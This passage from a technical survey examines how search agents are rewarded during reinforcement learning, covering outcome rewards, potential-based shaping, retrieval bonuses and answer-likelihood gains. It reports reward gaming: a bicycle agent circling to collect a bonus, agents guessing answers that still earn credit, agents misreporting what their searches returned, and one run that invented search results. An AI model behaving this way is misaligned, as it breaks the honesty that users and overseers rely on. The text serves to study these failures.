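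These results are consistent with Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, because a factor of n/log n is well within "polynomially harder". Cutting the number of attempts by a factor of seven would still be useful in training.

### When outcomes teach a model about steps

Training on outcomes can sometimes also teach a model to judge individual steps, as Uesato and colleagues found with their outcome reward model in mathematics. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) works out when to expect this. Its judge model reads a finished attempt, reasons in writing, labels each step as right or wrong, and predicts whether the attempt succeeded. GRPO rewards only this final prediction.

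They measure information in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The information that the judge's written reasoning contains about which steps are correct is at least

(uncertainty about the outcome before reasoning) − (uncertainty from the judge's error rate) − (uncertainty about the outcome that remains once every step label is known)

Suppose half the attempts succeed and the judge can't tell which at first glance, so the first term is 1 bit. If the judge ends up wrong 10% of the time, the second term is 0.47 bits. In a mathematical proof, the correctness of the steps almost determines the outcome, so the third term is close to zero. This means the reasoning must contain at least 0.53 bits about the steps. But if sound searches fail 20% of the time and faulty ones succeed 20% of the time, the third term rises to 0.72 bits. The bound then falls below zero and no longer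 guarantees that the reasoning contains any information about the steps.

On a test of finding the first error in mathematical solutions, training on 3,200 attempts with outcome labels raised a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model's score from 60.3 to 85.2. On agent tasks, the same model's accuracy at finding the first error rose only from 43.7% to 49.1%. On HotpotQA, two models gained only 0.8 points and a third lost 3.2. Fan and colleagues explain that agents often fail because of missing actions, too little evidence or unproductive exploration, without any single step being clearly wrong.

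The bound also does not cover whether the step labels are accurate. One older 7-billion-parameter model quickly got better at predicting outcomes, but its ability to locate errors peaked early and then declined. Fan and colleagues suspect that it had learned a shortcut for recognizing bad solutions. Models learned almost nothing about steps when they had to give labels without reasoning first.

### Paying for progress without changing the goal

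Many step rewards are bonuses added to the outcome reward, for instance for finding a useful document. Such bonuses can teach an agent the wrong behavior. In the classic example, from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), an agent had to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. The first experiments rewarded the agent for driving toward the goal but didn't penalize it for driving away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 meters in radius around its starting point, collecting the bonus on each lap.

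Klassen (2016), in slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives a numerical example of the problem. Each move has a reward of −1, and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. Adding a bonus of 3 for each move toward the goal raises the reward for a forward move to 2, while a backward move still gets −1. Each round trip then earns a net reward of 1, so an agent earns more by moving back and forth forever than by reaching the goal.

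The remedy is to charge 3 for moving away. A round trip then costs 2, as it did before anyone added a bonus. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, generalized this idea into potential-based shaping. Give each state s a score Φ(s), its potential, and pay the agent for the change in the score. A move from s to s′ earns an extra

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. With no discount (γ = 1), the bonuses over an attempt that visits s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on up to s_T add up to

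[Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₁)

The sum telescopes because every intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once. If all endings have the same potential, normally zero, the total bonus is −Φ(s₁), whatever the agent did in between. The same argument works from any state s, so shaping lowers the Q-value of every action in s by Φ(s). The ranking of actions therefore stays the same, and so does the best policy.

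Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged whatever scores it assigns to states, but good scores speed up learning. The ideal score for a state is its value under the best policy, because the agent can then choose well by looking only one step ahead. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for learners that keep a table of Q-values, shaping has the same effect as adding the scores to their initial estimates. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that, without further knowledge of the task, any bonus that isn't potential-based can make a worse policy optimal in some task.

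One test that Klassen describes resembles multi-hop search. An agent on a grid has to collect numbered flags in order before going to the goal, and its potential rises with each flag. For a search agent, the potential could be 0.5 for each different gold document found so far. Finding the same document again would then earn nothing. When the agent answers, it loses the accumulated bonus, because the final state has a potential of zero. A and C each earn 0.5 twice and lose 1 when they answer, but only A gets the reward of 1 for its answer.

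Shaping doesn't help GRPO if the trainer gives each attempt one advantage based on its total reward. The shaped totals of A, B, C and D are 1, 1, 0 and 0, the same as the outcome rewards, so C and D still tie in a group where every attempt is wrong. To benefit from shaping, the trainer has to credit the bonuses to individual steps or leave C's bonus in its total. The second option changes what the agent is rewarded for, so the guarantee no longer applies.

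IGPO, TRACE and OASES reward steps for making the right answer more likely. Each reward is a change in a state score, so the rewards add up to the final score minus the starting score. If the final score is never subtracted, the agent has an incentive to end in a state with a high score as well as to answer correctly.

### Wrong step rewards

Most of these theorems assume that the step-reward learner receives the true reward of each step, but real scorers make mistakes. The advantage theorem of Jia and colleagues allows for these mistakes. It bounds the loss at 2H × √(C × mean squared error of the scores), plus whatever the training algorithm fails to optimize, where H is the number of steps and C measures coverage. If the scores are typically off by 0.1 and coverage is perfect (C = 1), the first term is 0.8 for a four-step attempt, on a scale where the best possible reward is 1. For 40 steps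 it is 8, so the bound guarantees nothing, though actual losses may be far smaller.

Random errors in step labels also reduce their benefit. In Guo's analysis, if a fraction η of the labels is wrong, the benefit is multiplied by (1 − 2η)². With 30% of labels wrong, the 6.7-fold saving for 20 steps falls to about 1.1-fold, which is almost no saving.

Errors in scoring search steps are probably systematic. A check for the reference answer in the retrieved text misses useful first hops every time, and a judge model that favors confident reasoning will do so on every question. Training then pushes the agent toward whatever the scorer overrates, including behavior that was rare in the data used to test the scorer. The coefficient C is meant to account for this, but nobody can compute it for a language model.

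Potential-based shaping tolerates wrong scores better than the other methods here, because any fixed potential leaves the best policy unchanged. But a score based on the probabilities of the model being trained isn't fixed, because it changes with every update. Also, the policy that shaping preserves is the best one for the outcome reward. If that reward credits lucky guesses on questions where guessing works better than searching, an agent with perfectly designed shaping should still learn to guess.

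## Correct answers from faulty searches: what analyses of trajectories found

In theory, an outcome reward teaches an agent to guess wherever guessing works better than searching. Several research groups have examined the trajectories of trained agents, mostly Search-R1 and similar agents, to find out what they learn in practice. Good searches end in right answers more often than bad ones, but many good searches still end in wrong answers and many bad ones in right answers.

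### Searches with obvious faults

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters using exact match as the only reward, then examined their searches on seven question sets. They counted three faults that a program can detect: answering without searching, sending the same query more than once, and sending an invalid query, meaning one that had the wrong markers, was blank, or contained only punctuation. The 3B model made at least one of these mistakes in 23% of its attempts.

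| Model | Attempts | Retrieved text contains the answer | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | With a fault | 43.23% | 19.78% |
| 3B | Without a fault | 64.48% | 52.04% |
| 7B | With a fault | 37.43% | 17.40% |
| 7B | Without a fault | 67.92% | 56.90% |

These are correlations, and hard questions may cause both the faults and the wrong answers. An agent that finds the answer with its first query has little reason to send another, so duplicate queries will mostly occur in attempts that are already going badly. The gap in retrieval also exists partly by definition, since an agent that doesn't search can't retrieve anything. Comparing faulty and clean attempts at the same question would remove the effect of difficulty, but Wang and colleagues pooled all the attempts.

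Even if the faults caused the whole gap between faulty and clean attempts, eliminating them would have raised the 3B model's overall rate of retrieving the answer only from 59.5% to 64.5%. Two thirds of the 3B model's failures to retrieve the answer, and four fifths of the 7B model's, involved none of the three faults.

Wang and colleagues conclude that agents don't learn to search well from exact match alone, and they built DeSA, an agent first trained on a reward for retrieving the answer. But their fault counts don't show whether outcome training caused the faults or failed to remove them.

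Zhao and colleagues compared a trained agent with its untrained starting point, using a newer 8-billion-parameter model. They let the outcome-trained agent search on 2,000 questions with known gold documents. At each step, they also asked the untrained model to write the next query from the same search history. On average, a query from the trained agent retrieved 37.2% of the gold documents, compared with 41.7% for one from the untrained model. But only 4.2% of the trained agent's results repeated earlier ones, compared with 7.9% of the untrained model's. Outcome training made this agent's searches less repetitive, so it probably doesn't cause duplicate queries, but it didn't make individual queries better at finding evidence.

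### Where failed searches go wrong

Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *GlobalRAG*, studied Search-R1's wrong answers. They ran it on 300 questions from each of four multi-hop sets and on all 125 in Bamboogle, which produced 1,072 failures. For each failure, they checked whether the retrieved text contained the right answer. If it didn't, they used DeepSeek-R1 to diagnose the error from the trajectory. The diagnosis was nearly always either that the agent had no overall plan for breaking up the question or that its searches had drifted from their original aim.

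| Question set | Failures | Answer never retrieved | No overall plan | Drifted from the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 219 | 58.9% | 63.6% | 36.4% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 214 | 44.4% | 50.5% | 47.4% |
| MuSiQue | 275 | 85.5% | 67.2% | 30.6% |
| Bamboogle | 90 | 76.7% | 56.5% | 37.7% |
| WikiHop | 274 | 85.0% | 56.6% | 42.0% |

The last two columns are shares of the failures in which the agent never retrieved the answer, except that the WikiHop figures seem to cover all 274 failures.

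Across the five sets, the agent never retrieved the answer in 71% of its failures. In the other 29%, it had the answer in its context but still got the question wrong, as in attempt C. On 2WikiMultihopQA, more than half the failures were of this second kind. A reward for retrieving the answer would give all these attempts full credit and would not correct the misreading.

The split between missing plans and drifting searches is less reliable. It depends on how one model, DeepSeek-R1, classified the trajectories, and it leaves out another likely cause of failure, documents missing from the collection. Luo and colleagues also searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and the copy that Zhao and colleagues used lacked gold documents for 37% of training questions from three of the same sets, which no plan could have retrieved. DeepSeek-R1 put at most 6% of the cases from any set outside its two main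 categories, so it probably attributed some failures to the agent that were caused by gaps in the collection.

In *SearchAuditor*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,243 failed attempts at hard web questions by eight open-weight models, averaging 73 messages. For each attempt, an annotator marked the decisive error, the earliest decision that set the attempt on course to fail. The most common cause, at 27.2%, was mismanaging the candidate answers the agent was considering. Of the decisive errors, 45.9% came in the final third of the trajectory. In those attempts, an outcome reward of zero penalizes a long stretch of searching that contained no decisive error.

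This seems like a strong case for step rewards, but they require finding the error. The best automatic system in the study, running on GPT-5.5, picked the exact step 44.9% of the time and came within the annotators' margin 58.7% of the time. It was told that the attempt had failed but wasn't given the right answer. The study kept only failures that annotators could explain from the trajectory, so the system's accuracy over all failures may be lower.

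### Whether the reasoning follows the evidence

An agent can also find the right page, write reasoning that has nothing to do with it, and still earn the full outcome reward. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, defined three measures of faithfulness to detect such breaks:

- Think-search faithfulness is the share of queries that follow from a gap the agent identified in the reasoning just before.
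- Information-think faithfulness is the share of searches after which the agent's reasoning makes proper use of the results.
- Think-answer faithfulness is the share of final answers that the last piece of reasoning supports.

A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gives a yes or no for each query and for each piece of reasoning that follows a search. A program checks whether the text of the final answer appears in the last piece of reasoning. Zhou and colleagues also scored the queries and final answers with an entailment model, which predicts whether one text implies another.

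The table gives the measures for published agents on HotpotQA, using the judge for the first two and the text check for the third.

| Agent | Exact match | Think-search | Information-think | Think-answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 7B | 43.3% | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Search-R1 7B with a format reward | 43.6% | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| ReSearch 7B base | 40.6% | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.91 |
| ReSearch 7B instruct | 43.5% | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
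| DeSA 7B | 42.4% | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| DeSA 3B | 35.2% | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.69 |

Even the best of these agents used what it had retrieved in only 59% of cases. Accuracy also did not reliably indicate faithfulness. Adding a format reward to Search-R1 left its accuracy almost unchanged but lowered its information-think faithfulness score from 0.56 to 0.24.

DeSA's low scores are surprising because it is the only agent here trained on a reward for finding the answer. One possible explanation is that this reward depends only on the retrieved text, so the agent can skip reasoning about that text without lowering its reward. However, DeSA also differs from Search-R1 in its starting model and training algorithm, so the comparison doesn't prove that the reward caused the low scores.

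Skipped reasoning explains much of the drop in the version of Search-R1 with a format reward. Zhou and colleagues read its trajectories and found that it often went straight from the results to its next query without commenting on the documents. It also tended to keep searching until the software forced it to answer. A low score therefore often means that the agent wrote no account of the evidence, rather than a false one.

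Agents also misreport what their searches returned. In one example, an agent was asked what title Louisa Goldman's husband held. The search results listed Samuel Sachs and Louisa Goldman as Walter Sachs's parents, which identifies Samuel as her husband. The agent wrote that there was no information about her husband, repeated the same query, and answered "partner", which was her son Walter's position at Goldman Sachs according to the retrieved article.

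To check the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, one author labeled 100 examples of information-think faithfulness by hand. The judge agreed with 87 of the labels, for a kappa of 0.74, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. That is enough to establish that Search-R1 scores higher than DeSA, but one person's labels are weak evidence that the true figure is 0.56 rather than, say, 0.50. The judge's instructions are also looser than the definition. They require only that the reasoning "considers" the retrieved information, so attempt C, in which the agent misreads the director's article, might well pass.

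The other two measures are less stable. For Search-R1 on HotpotQA, think-answer faithfulness was 0.77 by the text check but 0.46 by the entailment model, which often rejects short answers that the reasoning supports. For DeSA 3B, the judge and the entailment model gave think-search scores of 0.36 and 0.64 and agreed on fewer than half the queries. For Search-R1 on Natural Questions, they agreed on 94.7% of queries, but kappa was only 0.06. Zhou and colleagues attribute such low kappas to lopsided labels. When almost every query passes, two scorers can agree on most queries but disagree about which few should fail.

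All these scores measure whether pieces of text are consistent with each other, so they can't show that the agent reached its answer by the reasoning it wrote down.

### Right answers without the evidence

The clearest evidence of guessing comes from the 3,321 training questions for which Zhao and colleagues' copy of Wikipedia lacked gold documents. Their outcome-trained agent answered 831 of these correctly in every attempt and another 866 in some attempts but not all.

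Only the 866 mixed groups affected training, since unanimous groups have advantages of zero. In a mixed group, the rarer right answers are, the larger the advantage each one gets. If one attempt in a group of eight happens to guess correctly, its advantage is +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. One of those seven may have searched carefully and failed only because the document it needed wasn't there. Training on this group makes the agent more likely to guess and less likely to search carefully.

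Assigning credit to individual steps didn't solve this. Zhao and colleagues also trained agents with three methods that assign such credit without using gold documents, and these agents produced 698, 859 and 890 mixed groups on the same questions.

The figure of 866 may include some answers the agent actually found in other articles, but it leaves out every guess the agent made when the documents were available.

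Larger models working on harder tasks also often give unsupported right answers. Vohra, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DeReAct*, gave three models the 165 questions in a public part of GAIA, a test for general AI assistants. A judge model that didn't have the reference answers then read the trajectories.

| Model | Right answers with complete evidence | Right answers with an admitted guess | Wrong answers with complete evidence |
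|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 72.4% | 10.0% | 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.5% | 7.6% | 33.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 5.6% | 29.8% |

Roughly a fifth to a quarter of the right answers lacked complete evidence, and in most of those cases the agent didn't disclose that it was guessing. In a sizable share of the wrong answers, the agent had collected all the evidence it needed. *FinFIRST* (2026), a test of financial research with detailed grading criteria for each question, found a similar share of right answers without complete evidence, 201 of 1,150 (17.5%). Neither study trained the agents it tested, so these results don't isolate the effect of outcome rewards, but they do show how often a reward based only on the answer would go to incomplete research.

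### Guesses, memories and poor accounts

An agent that gives a correct but unsupported answer may have guessed, remembered the answer, or found it and described its search badly. Each of these needs a different test and a different correction.

A guess can be right by chance, as in attempt B, but guessing will often fail on the next question. *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) shows this with pairs of cases in which a model has the same information but a hidden value makes its answer right in one case and wrong in the other. In 64 cases that needed more evidence, a program that checked for support, without access to the correct answers, caught 21 unsupported final claims, of which eleven were right and ten were wrong. When the program had the model fetch the missing evidence, the model corrected all ten wrong answers and kept all eleven right ones.

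Answering from memory is harder to detect, because an agent that remembers the answer will be right every time. If the model learned the director's birthplace before it was trained to search, it may still send two sensible queries, ignore the results and answer from memory. The 831 questions that Zhao and colleagues' agent always answered correctly probably include many such cases. A blind guess with a one-in-five chance of success would be right in all four attempts only once in 625 groups.

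*SAAS* (2026) points out that agents trained on outcome rewards alone may search for what they already know, because nothing penalizes the extra searches. Its training method compares attempts with the search tool on and off to identify questions the agent can answer without searching. For these questions, the "no search" that Wang and colleagues count as a fault would be the efficient choice.

*Demystifying Deep Search* (2025) tests whether an agent found each fact in a chain, already knew it, or had no basis for its answer. The test hides each fact until the agent has visited the page before it, and records which pages the agent visits. If the agent skipped a fact, the testers check whether the model already knew it by asking a fill-in-the-blank question, such as who Kane Cornes's brother is.

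A more direct test is to change the evidence and see whether the answer changes. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) did this with AI agents on scientific problems. After a correct run, the agent repeated the problem once with the key evidence withdrawn and once with it flipped to support a different answer. A correct answer counted as grounded only if the agent reacted to the withdrawal and followed the flip. The Claude agents scored 95% on accuracy but 41% when only grounded answers counted. Roughly a fifth of the correct runs fitted the pattern expected if the agent had answered from memory, and a similar share fitted the pattern expected if it had ruled out alternatives. The two agents that answered every question correctly had the lowest grounded scores, but with only six agents this could be chance.

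Finally, an agent may search well but give an unfaithful account of the search. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (2025) describes a ReSearch agent that had to name the winner of the first *Celebrity Big Brother* on Channel 5. It retrieved conclusive evidence and gave the right answer, but its written reasoning was completely ungrounded. Citations can also be unfaithful. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that some of the claims chat assistants made were supported by pages they had retrieved but never cited. Other claims, which were less accurate, had no support in any retrieved page and probably came from memory.

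The Channel 5 case and the decorative search would lead a trainer to opposite choices of reward. Rewarding agents for retrieving the right document gives both full credit, although only one may have used the document. If the reward is for faithful reasoning, neither gets credit, even though one may have searched exactly as it should.

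## Experiments that reward finding the right documents

Many step rewards depend on whether a search found a gold document or any text containing the reference answer. Experiments with these retrieval rewards have had mixed results. StepSearch and DeSA report that a retrieval reward made their agents more accurate, but adding one to the Search-R1 agent didn't help and sometimes did harm.

### StepSearch

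Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *StepSearch*, built their training data from MuSiQue, which splits each question into sub-questions and marks a gold document for each. They used GPT-4o to turn the sub-questions into coherent question-and-answer pairs and to write several search queries for each pair. They ran the queries on sources such as Google, Bing and a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and kept those that returned valid results from at least half the sources. This produced about 60,000 reference queries for about 19,000 questions.

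At the end of an attempt, the agent earns the F1 score of its answer plus a smaller keyword score. For each sub-question, the keyword score takes the best word overlap between any query the agent sent and any reference query, and then averages over the sub-questions. The agent also earns a reward after each search:

search reward = gain − repetition penalty

To compute the gain, the trainer finds the retrieved document most similar to each gold document. Similarity runs from 0 to 1 and depends on shared words, with rare words counting more. The trainer subtracts from this similarity the best one from earlier searches for the same gold document, counts negative results as zero, and averages over the gold documents. The repetition penalty is the share of retrieved documents that earlier searches had returned.

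The question about the director of film F has two gold documents. Suppose each has a similarity of 1 to itself and 0 to everything else. Attempt A earns 0.5 for finding the film's article and 0.5 for finding the director's. If the film's article appears again among the three results of the second search, the penalty is 1/3 and that search earns 0.17. Attempt D earns nothing for its first useless query and −1 for repeating it. The gains in an attempt total at most 1, so one duplicate search can cancel everything an agent earned by finding evidence.

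The gains telescope like potential-based shaping, but StepSearch never subtracts the final value, so collecting gold documents pays even if the answer is wrong.

StepSearch places each search reward on the last token of its round and the answer reward on the last token of the attempt. It trains with PPO, which uses its second network's predictions to pass credit back to earlier tokens. The table compares StepSearch with PPO trained only on the answer's F1 score, with both scored by exact match.

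| Model and reward | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B base, answer only | 22.3% | 22.5% | 9.0% | 17.6% |
| 3B base, StepSearch | 32.9% | 33.9% | 18.1% | 32.8% |
| 7B base, answer only | 37.4% | 28.2% | 19.8% | 43.2% |
| 7B base, StepSearch | 38.0% | 38.5% | 21.6% | 46.7% |

The 3B model gained about ten points or more on three of the datasets and nine on MuSiQue. The 7B model gained ten points on 2WikiMultihopQA but less than four on the others. One likely reason is that the larger model already searched well. In a test on MuSiQue, the 7B version of Search-R1 retrieved 81.4% of the target documents and the 7B version of StepSearch retrieved 85.5%. The 3B versions retrieved 63.9% and 83.3%, respectively.

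It's less clear which part of the reward helped. With the 3B model, adding only the gain to the answer reward raised average exact match over the four sets from 18.0% to 29.8%, as much as the full method achieved. With the 7B model, the full method averaged 36.2%. Removing the repetition penalty lowered this to 31.5%, slightly below the 32.4% it reached with neither the penalty nor the gain. Rewarding gold documents therefore accounted for nearly all the improvement in the 3B model, but didn't improve the 7B model without the penalty.

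When the keyword score was the only search reward, training could collapse. In one attempt, the agent wrote malformed queries that never reached the search engine and then made up the results.

### The bonus that didn't help Search-R1

Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, tested a simpler reward on Search-R1. They first added a reward for following the required format, which raised the 3B base model's average exact match over seven question sets from 30.3% to 38.9% under PPO. They then added a bonus of 0.1 for attempts that gave a wrong answer but had retrieved text containing the right one. With the 3B model, a correctly formatted attempt earned 1 for a right answer, 0.3 for a wrong answer with the bonus, and 0.2 for a wrong answer without it.

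| Model and algorithm | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 3B base, PPO | 38.9% | 34.0% |
| 3B base, GRPO | 38.2% | 38.5% |
| 7B base, PPO | 43.4% | 41.9% |
| 7B base, GRPO | 42.0% | 41.0% |

The 7B model trained with PPO did worse with larger bonuses. Jin and colleagues suggest that the outcome reward already teaches an agent to write good queries, since finding relevant text makes a right answer more likely. This would explain why the bonus didn't help, but not why it did harm. They also suggest that the text check constrains the agent too much and pulls it away from the search behavior it would otherwise have learned. This is possible, but they report no analysis of the trajectories to support it.

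The bonus only reduces the advantage of a right answer over a wrong one from 0.8 to 0.7, so its size does not easily explain the five-point drop for the 3B model. The other three changes are small, and the study gives one score per setting, so some of the drop may be due to an unlucky training run.

### DeSA's two stages

Wang and colleagues, who had counted search faults in outcome-trained agents, designed DeSA to remove those faults. In the first stage, an attempt earns 1 if any retrieved text contains the reference answer and 0 otherwise, whatever the agent answers. In the second stage, an attempt earns a reward only if the agent's answer exactly matches the reference answer. Both stages use GRPO. The table shows the 3B model's results during training.

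| Measure | Outcome reward only | DeSA after stage 1 | DeSA after stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts with a search fault | 23.36% | 14.60% | 6.96% |
| Retrieved text contains the answer | 59.5% | 62.55% | 64.5% |
| Exact match | 36.0% | 29.2% | 40.3% |

Nearly half of the drop in faults came in the second stage, when the agent received no reward for searching well. An outcome reward can evidently reduce an agent's search faults if the agent starts with reasonable search habits. This weakens the team's argument that outcome rewards fail to improve searching, but supports their decision to teach searching first.

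The first stage has to be short because it doesn't reward the agent for answering well. Exact match peaked after about 50 training steps and then fell sharply, while retrieval kept improving. Wang and colleagues tried starting the second stage after 50, 100 and 200 steps. When they started it after exact match had fallen, the agent needed much more training to recover and the second stage was less stable.

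They also tested other rewards on the 3B model. These scores are averages over seven question sets, with each set counting equally.

| Training | Average exact match |
|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 33.6% |
| One stage, half for retrieving the answer and half for exact match | 35.0% |
| Two stages (DeSA) | 36.3% |
| Two stages, with a penalty for search faults in stage 1 | 34.7% |
| Two stages, with stage 1 scored by the share of documents containing the answer | 35.4% |

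The penalty cut visible faults after the first stage from 14.6% to 5.1%, but the agent then retrieved the answer less often during training and ended up less accurate.

The outcome-only scores in this table are identical on all seven sets to the scores Jin and colleagues published for the same model trained with GRPO. DeSA's 2.7-point lead over outcome-only training therefore seems to be between training runs by two different groups. Its 1.3-point lead over the combined reward is between runs by the same group, but it is small.

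### The four attempts rescored

The table compares these rewards on the four example attempts. It assumes that only the director's article contains the answer and that only D's second search returns a repeated document. The StepSearch column leaves out the answer and keyword rewards.

| Attempt | Outcome only | Search-R1 bonus (3B) | DeSA stage 1 | DeSA's combined reward | StepSearch, per search |
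|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: finds both articles, answers correctly | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| B: finds the first, guesses correctly | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C: finds both, misreads the second | 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| D: sends a useless query twice | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0, −1 |

The Search-R1 bonus barely changes the advantages GRPO computes for this group. A and B still get +1.00, while C gets −0.86 and D gets −1.13. The combined reward gives A an advantage of +1.41, B and C zero, and D −1.41, so training no longer encourages B's guess or punishes C's searches. That reward withholds credit from B for the article it never found, whereas the Search-R1 bonus applies only to wrong answers and so treats A and B the same.

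Both rewards still give every token in an attempt the same advantage, so C's misreading gets the same credit as its searches. StepSearch can give positive rewards to C's searches and zero to its answer.

### Whether separate stages explain the disagreement

Separating the stages explains at most part of the difference. Training with DeSA's combined reward in a single stage still scored 1.4 points above outcome-only training, about half of the full method's lead. The Search-R1 experiment also used a smaller bonus, withheld it from correct answers, and started from base models instead of instruct models. Its largest drop came under PPO, which DeSA didn't use.

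A bonus for wrong answers can work under GRPO, though the evidence is modest. In *SIGHT*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026) had an agent take notes on its search results and gave it a reward of 0.2 when its answer was wrong but its notes contained the right one. Removing this reward lowered a 3B model's average exact match from 37.3% to 36.5%. However, an agent that took no notes scored 36.9%, so about half of the bonus's benefit was offsetting the harm from unrewarded notes.

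*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that one stage can be enough. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO under each reward, using the same 14,000 questions and training budget. One retrieval reward checked for the answer text, and another measured the share of sub-questions for which the agent had found the gold passages. The agent got no reward for repeated finds.

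They added each reward to the agent's training in two ways. The simpler one added at most 0.25 to the attempt's total reward. The other compared each search with searches at the same step in other attempts at the same question, and raised or lowered the advantage of that query's tokens accordingly. As a check, they also shuffled these adjustments among the attempts. With outcome rewards alone, the agent reached an average F1 of 51.3 over seven question sets.

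| Retrieval reward | Added to the attempt's total | Credited to the query | Shuffled among queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer text retrieved | 52.7 | 53.5 | 50.4 |
| Gold passages retrieved | 52.6 | 54.3 | 52.2 |

Every unshuffled version beat outcome-only training without a separate search stage. Giving the credit to the right query helped more than adding it to the total, especially with gold passages. However, crediting queries can't penalize B for the missing article, because B never sent a second query.

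Some of these differences may be due to chance. Huang and colleagues also tried withholding credit for a passage until the agent had found the evidence for earlier sub-questions. This rule reduced the credit in only 310 of 7,680 sampled training attempts, yet the agent trained with it scored 53.0 instead of 54.3. If such a rare change can move the score this much, a similar gap between two other rewards is weak evidence that one is better.

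Their results also cast doubt on a common argument for step rewards, that they help most when every attempt fails. In a group of failed attempts like C and D, GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, so even a tiny retrieval bonus gives C an advantage of about +1 and D about −1. But in a sample of 183 groups where every answer scored zero, the answer-text reward gave the attempts different scores in only 35. When Huang and colleagues credited gold passages only in groups with tied answer scores, average F1 was 52.1. Crediting them only in the other groups gave 54.0, nearly the full benefit.

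Most of the improvement seems to come from finding more evidence. On 1,200 held-out questions, the agent trained with query credit for gold passages found the evidence for 32.0% of sub-questions on average, compared with 27.5% for the outcome-only agent. When the two agents found evidence for the same share of sub-questions, their answers were about equally good. So the reward probably made the agent better at searching but did little for attempts like C, which fail after the search has succeeded.

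### What a document check misses

Gold labels take a lot of work to create. Huang and colleagues built their questions from facts in Wikidata, linked each fact to a Wikipedia passage, and recorded which facts depended on which others. The questions all begin with "What is the name of", so an agent trained on them practices on a narrow kind of question.

A gold label also covers only the sources that the dataset's builders chose. An agent might learn the director's birthplace from a list of people born in a city. That is good evidence, but a strict check for the gold document would give it no reward. *SEEDS* (2026) reduces this problem on HotpotQA. Its agent earns credit the first time it opens each gold page and loses some for opening irrelevant pages, but other pages that contain the answer count as neutral. The gold document can also be missing from the collection, in which case no query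 can earn the full reward. Zhao and colleagues found such gaps in the widely used 2018 copy of Wikipedia.

The answer-text check accepts any source but can give credit by accident. Suppose the director was born in New Zealand and the film's article contains the phrase "a New Zealand drama". B's single search would earn the full reward in DeSA's first stage, even though the article doesn't include the director's birthplace. The check is useless for yes-or-no questions because almost any page contains the word "no". Yes and no make up 31% of the answers in 2WikiMultihopQA.

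Both checks also reward queries that took no skill, because some questions are easy to search for. *QREF* (2026) trains a separate model to rewrite an agent's queries and rewards it for retrieving more of the needed evidence than the original queries did. It also penalizes rewrites that return empty or malformed results.

*QAgent* (2025) replaces the text check with a test of whether the documents are useful. It reverses DeSA's order, training first on the agent's own answers and then on its searches. In the second stage, a frozen model, which training doesn't change, answers from the documents the agent retrieved, and the agent earns a reward if that answer is right. The agent gets credit for any source that leads to the right answer, and is less likely to be rewarded for a document that mentions the answer by accident. But the frozen model may be able to answer correctly without the documents,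 and then even a useless search can earn the reward.

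## Experiments that reward a step for making the right answer more likely

Rewarding an agent for retrieving documents requires either labels for the right documents or a page that contains the answer's exact text. A trainer can avoid both by rewarding the answer-likelihood gain, which is the rise in the reference answer's probability after a step. This reward can credit any source that helps, including a first search that returns the director's name but no country. Several groups report large improvements from using it. But it sometimes penalizes good searches, and a common way of normalizing it can reward useless ones.

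### Scoring the answer after every step

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, introduced IGPO, which several later methods build on. After each search, the trainer takes the transcript so far and appends a sentence saying that there is now enough information to answer, followed by the reference answer. The model writes nothing at this point. The trainer reads off the probability the model gives to each token of the reference answer and averages the logarithms:

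ℓₜ = (1/L) × [log p(a₁) + log p(a₂) + … + log p(a_L)]

Here L is the number of tokens in the answer, and p(aⱼ) is the probability of the j-th token given the question, the transcript up to step t and the answer's earlier tokens. The reward for step t is ℓₜ − ℓₜ₋₁. Because of the logarithm, a rise from 1% to 2% counts as much as a rise from 30% to 60%. The trainer can score every step in one pass through the model, which adds less than 0.02% to training time.

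IGPO then normalizes the gains by subtracting the mean of all the gains in the group and dividing by their standard deviation. It normalizes the outcome rewards separately. The tokens in each step get the undiscounted sum of that step's normalized reward and those of all later steps, including the outcome reward.

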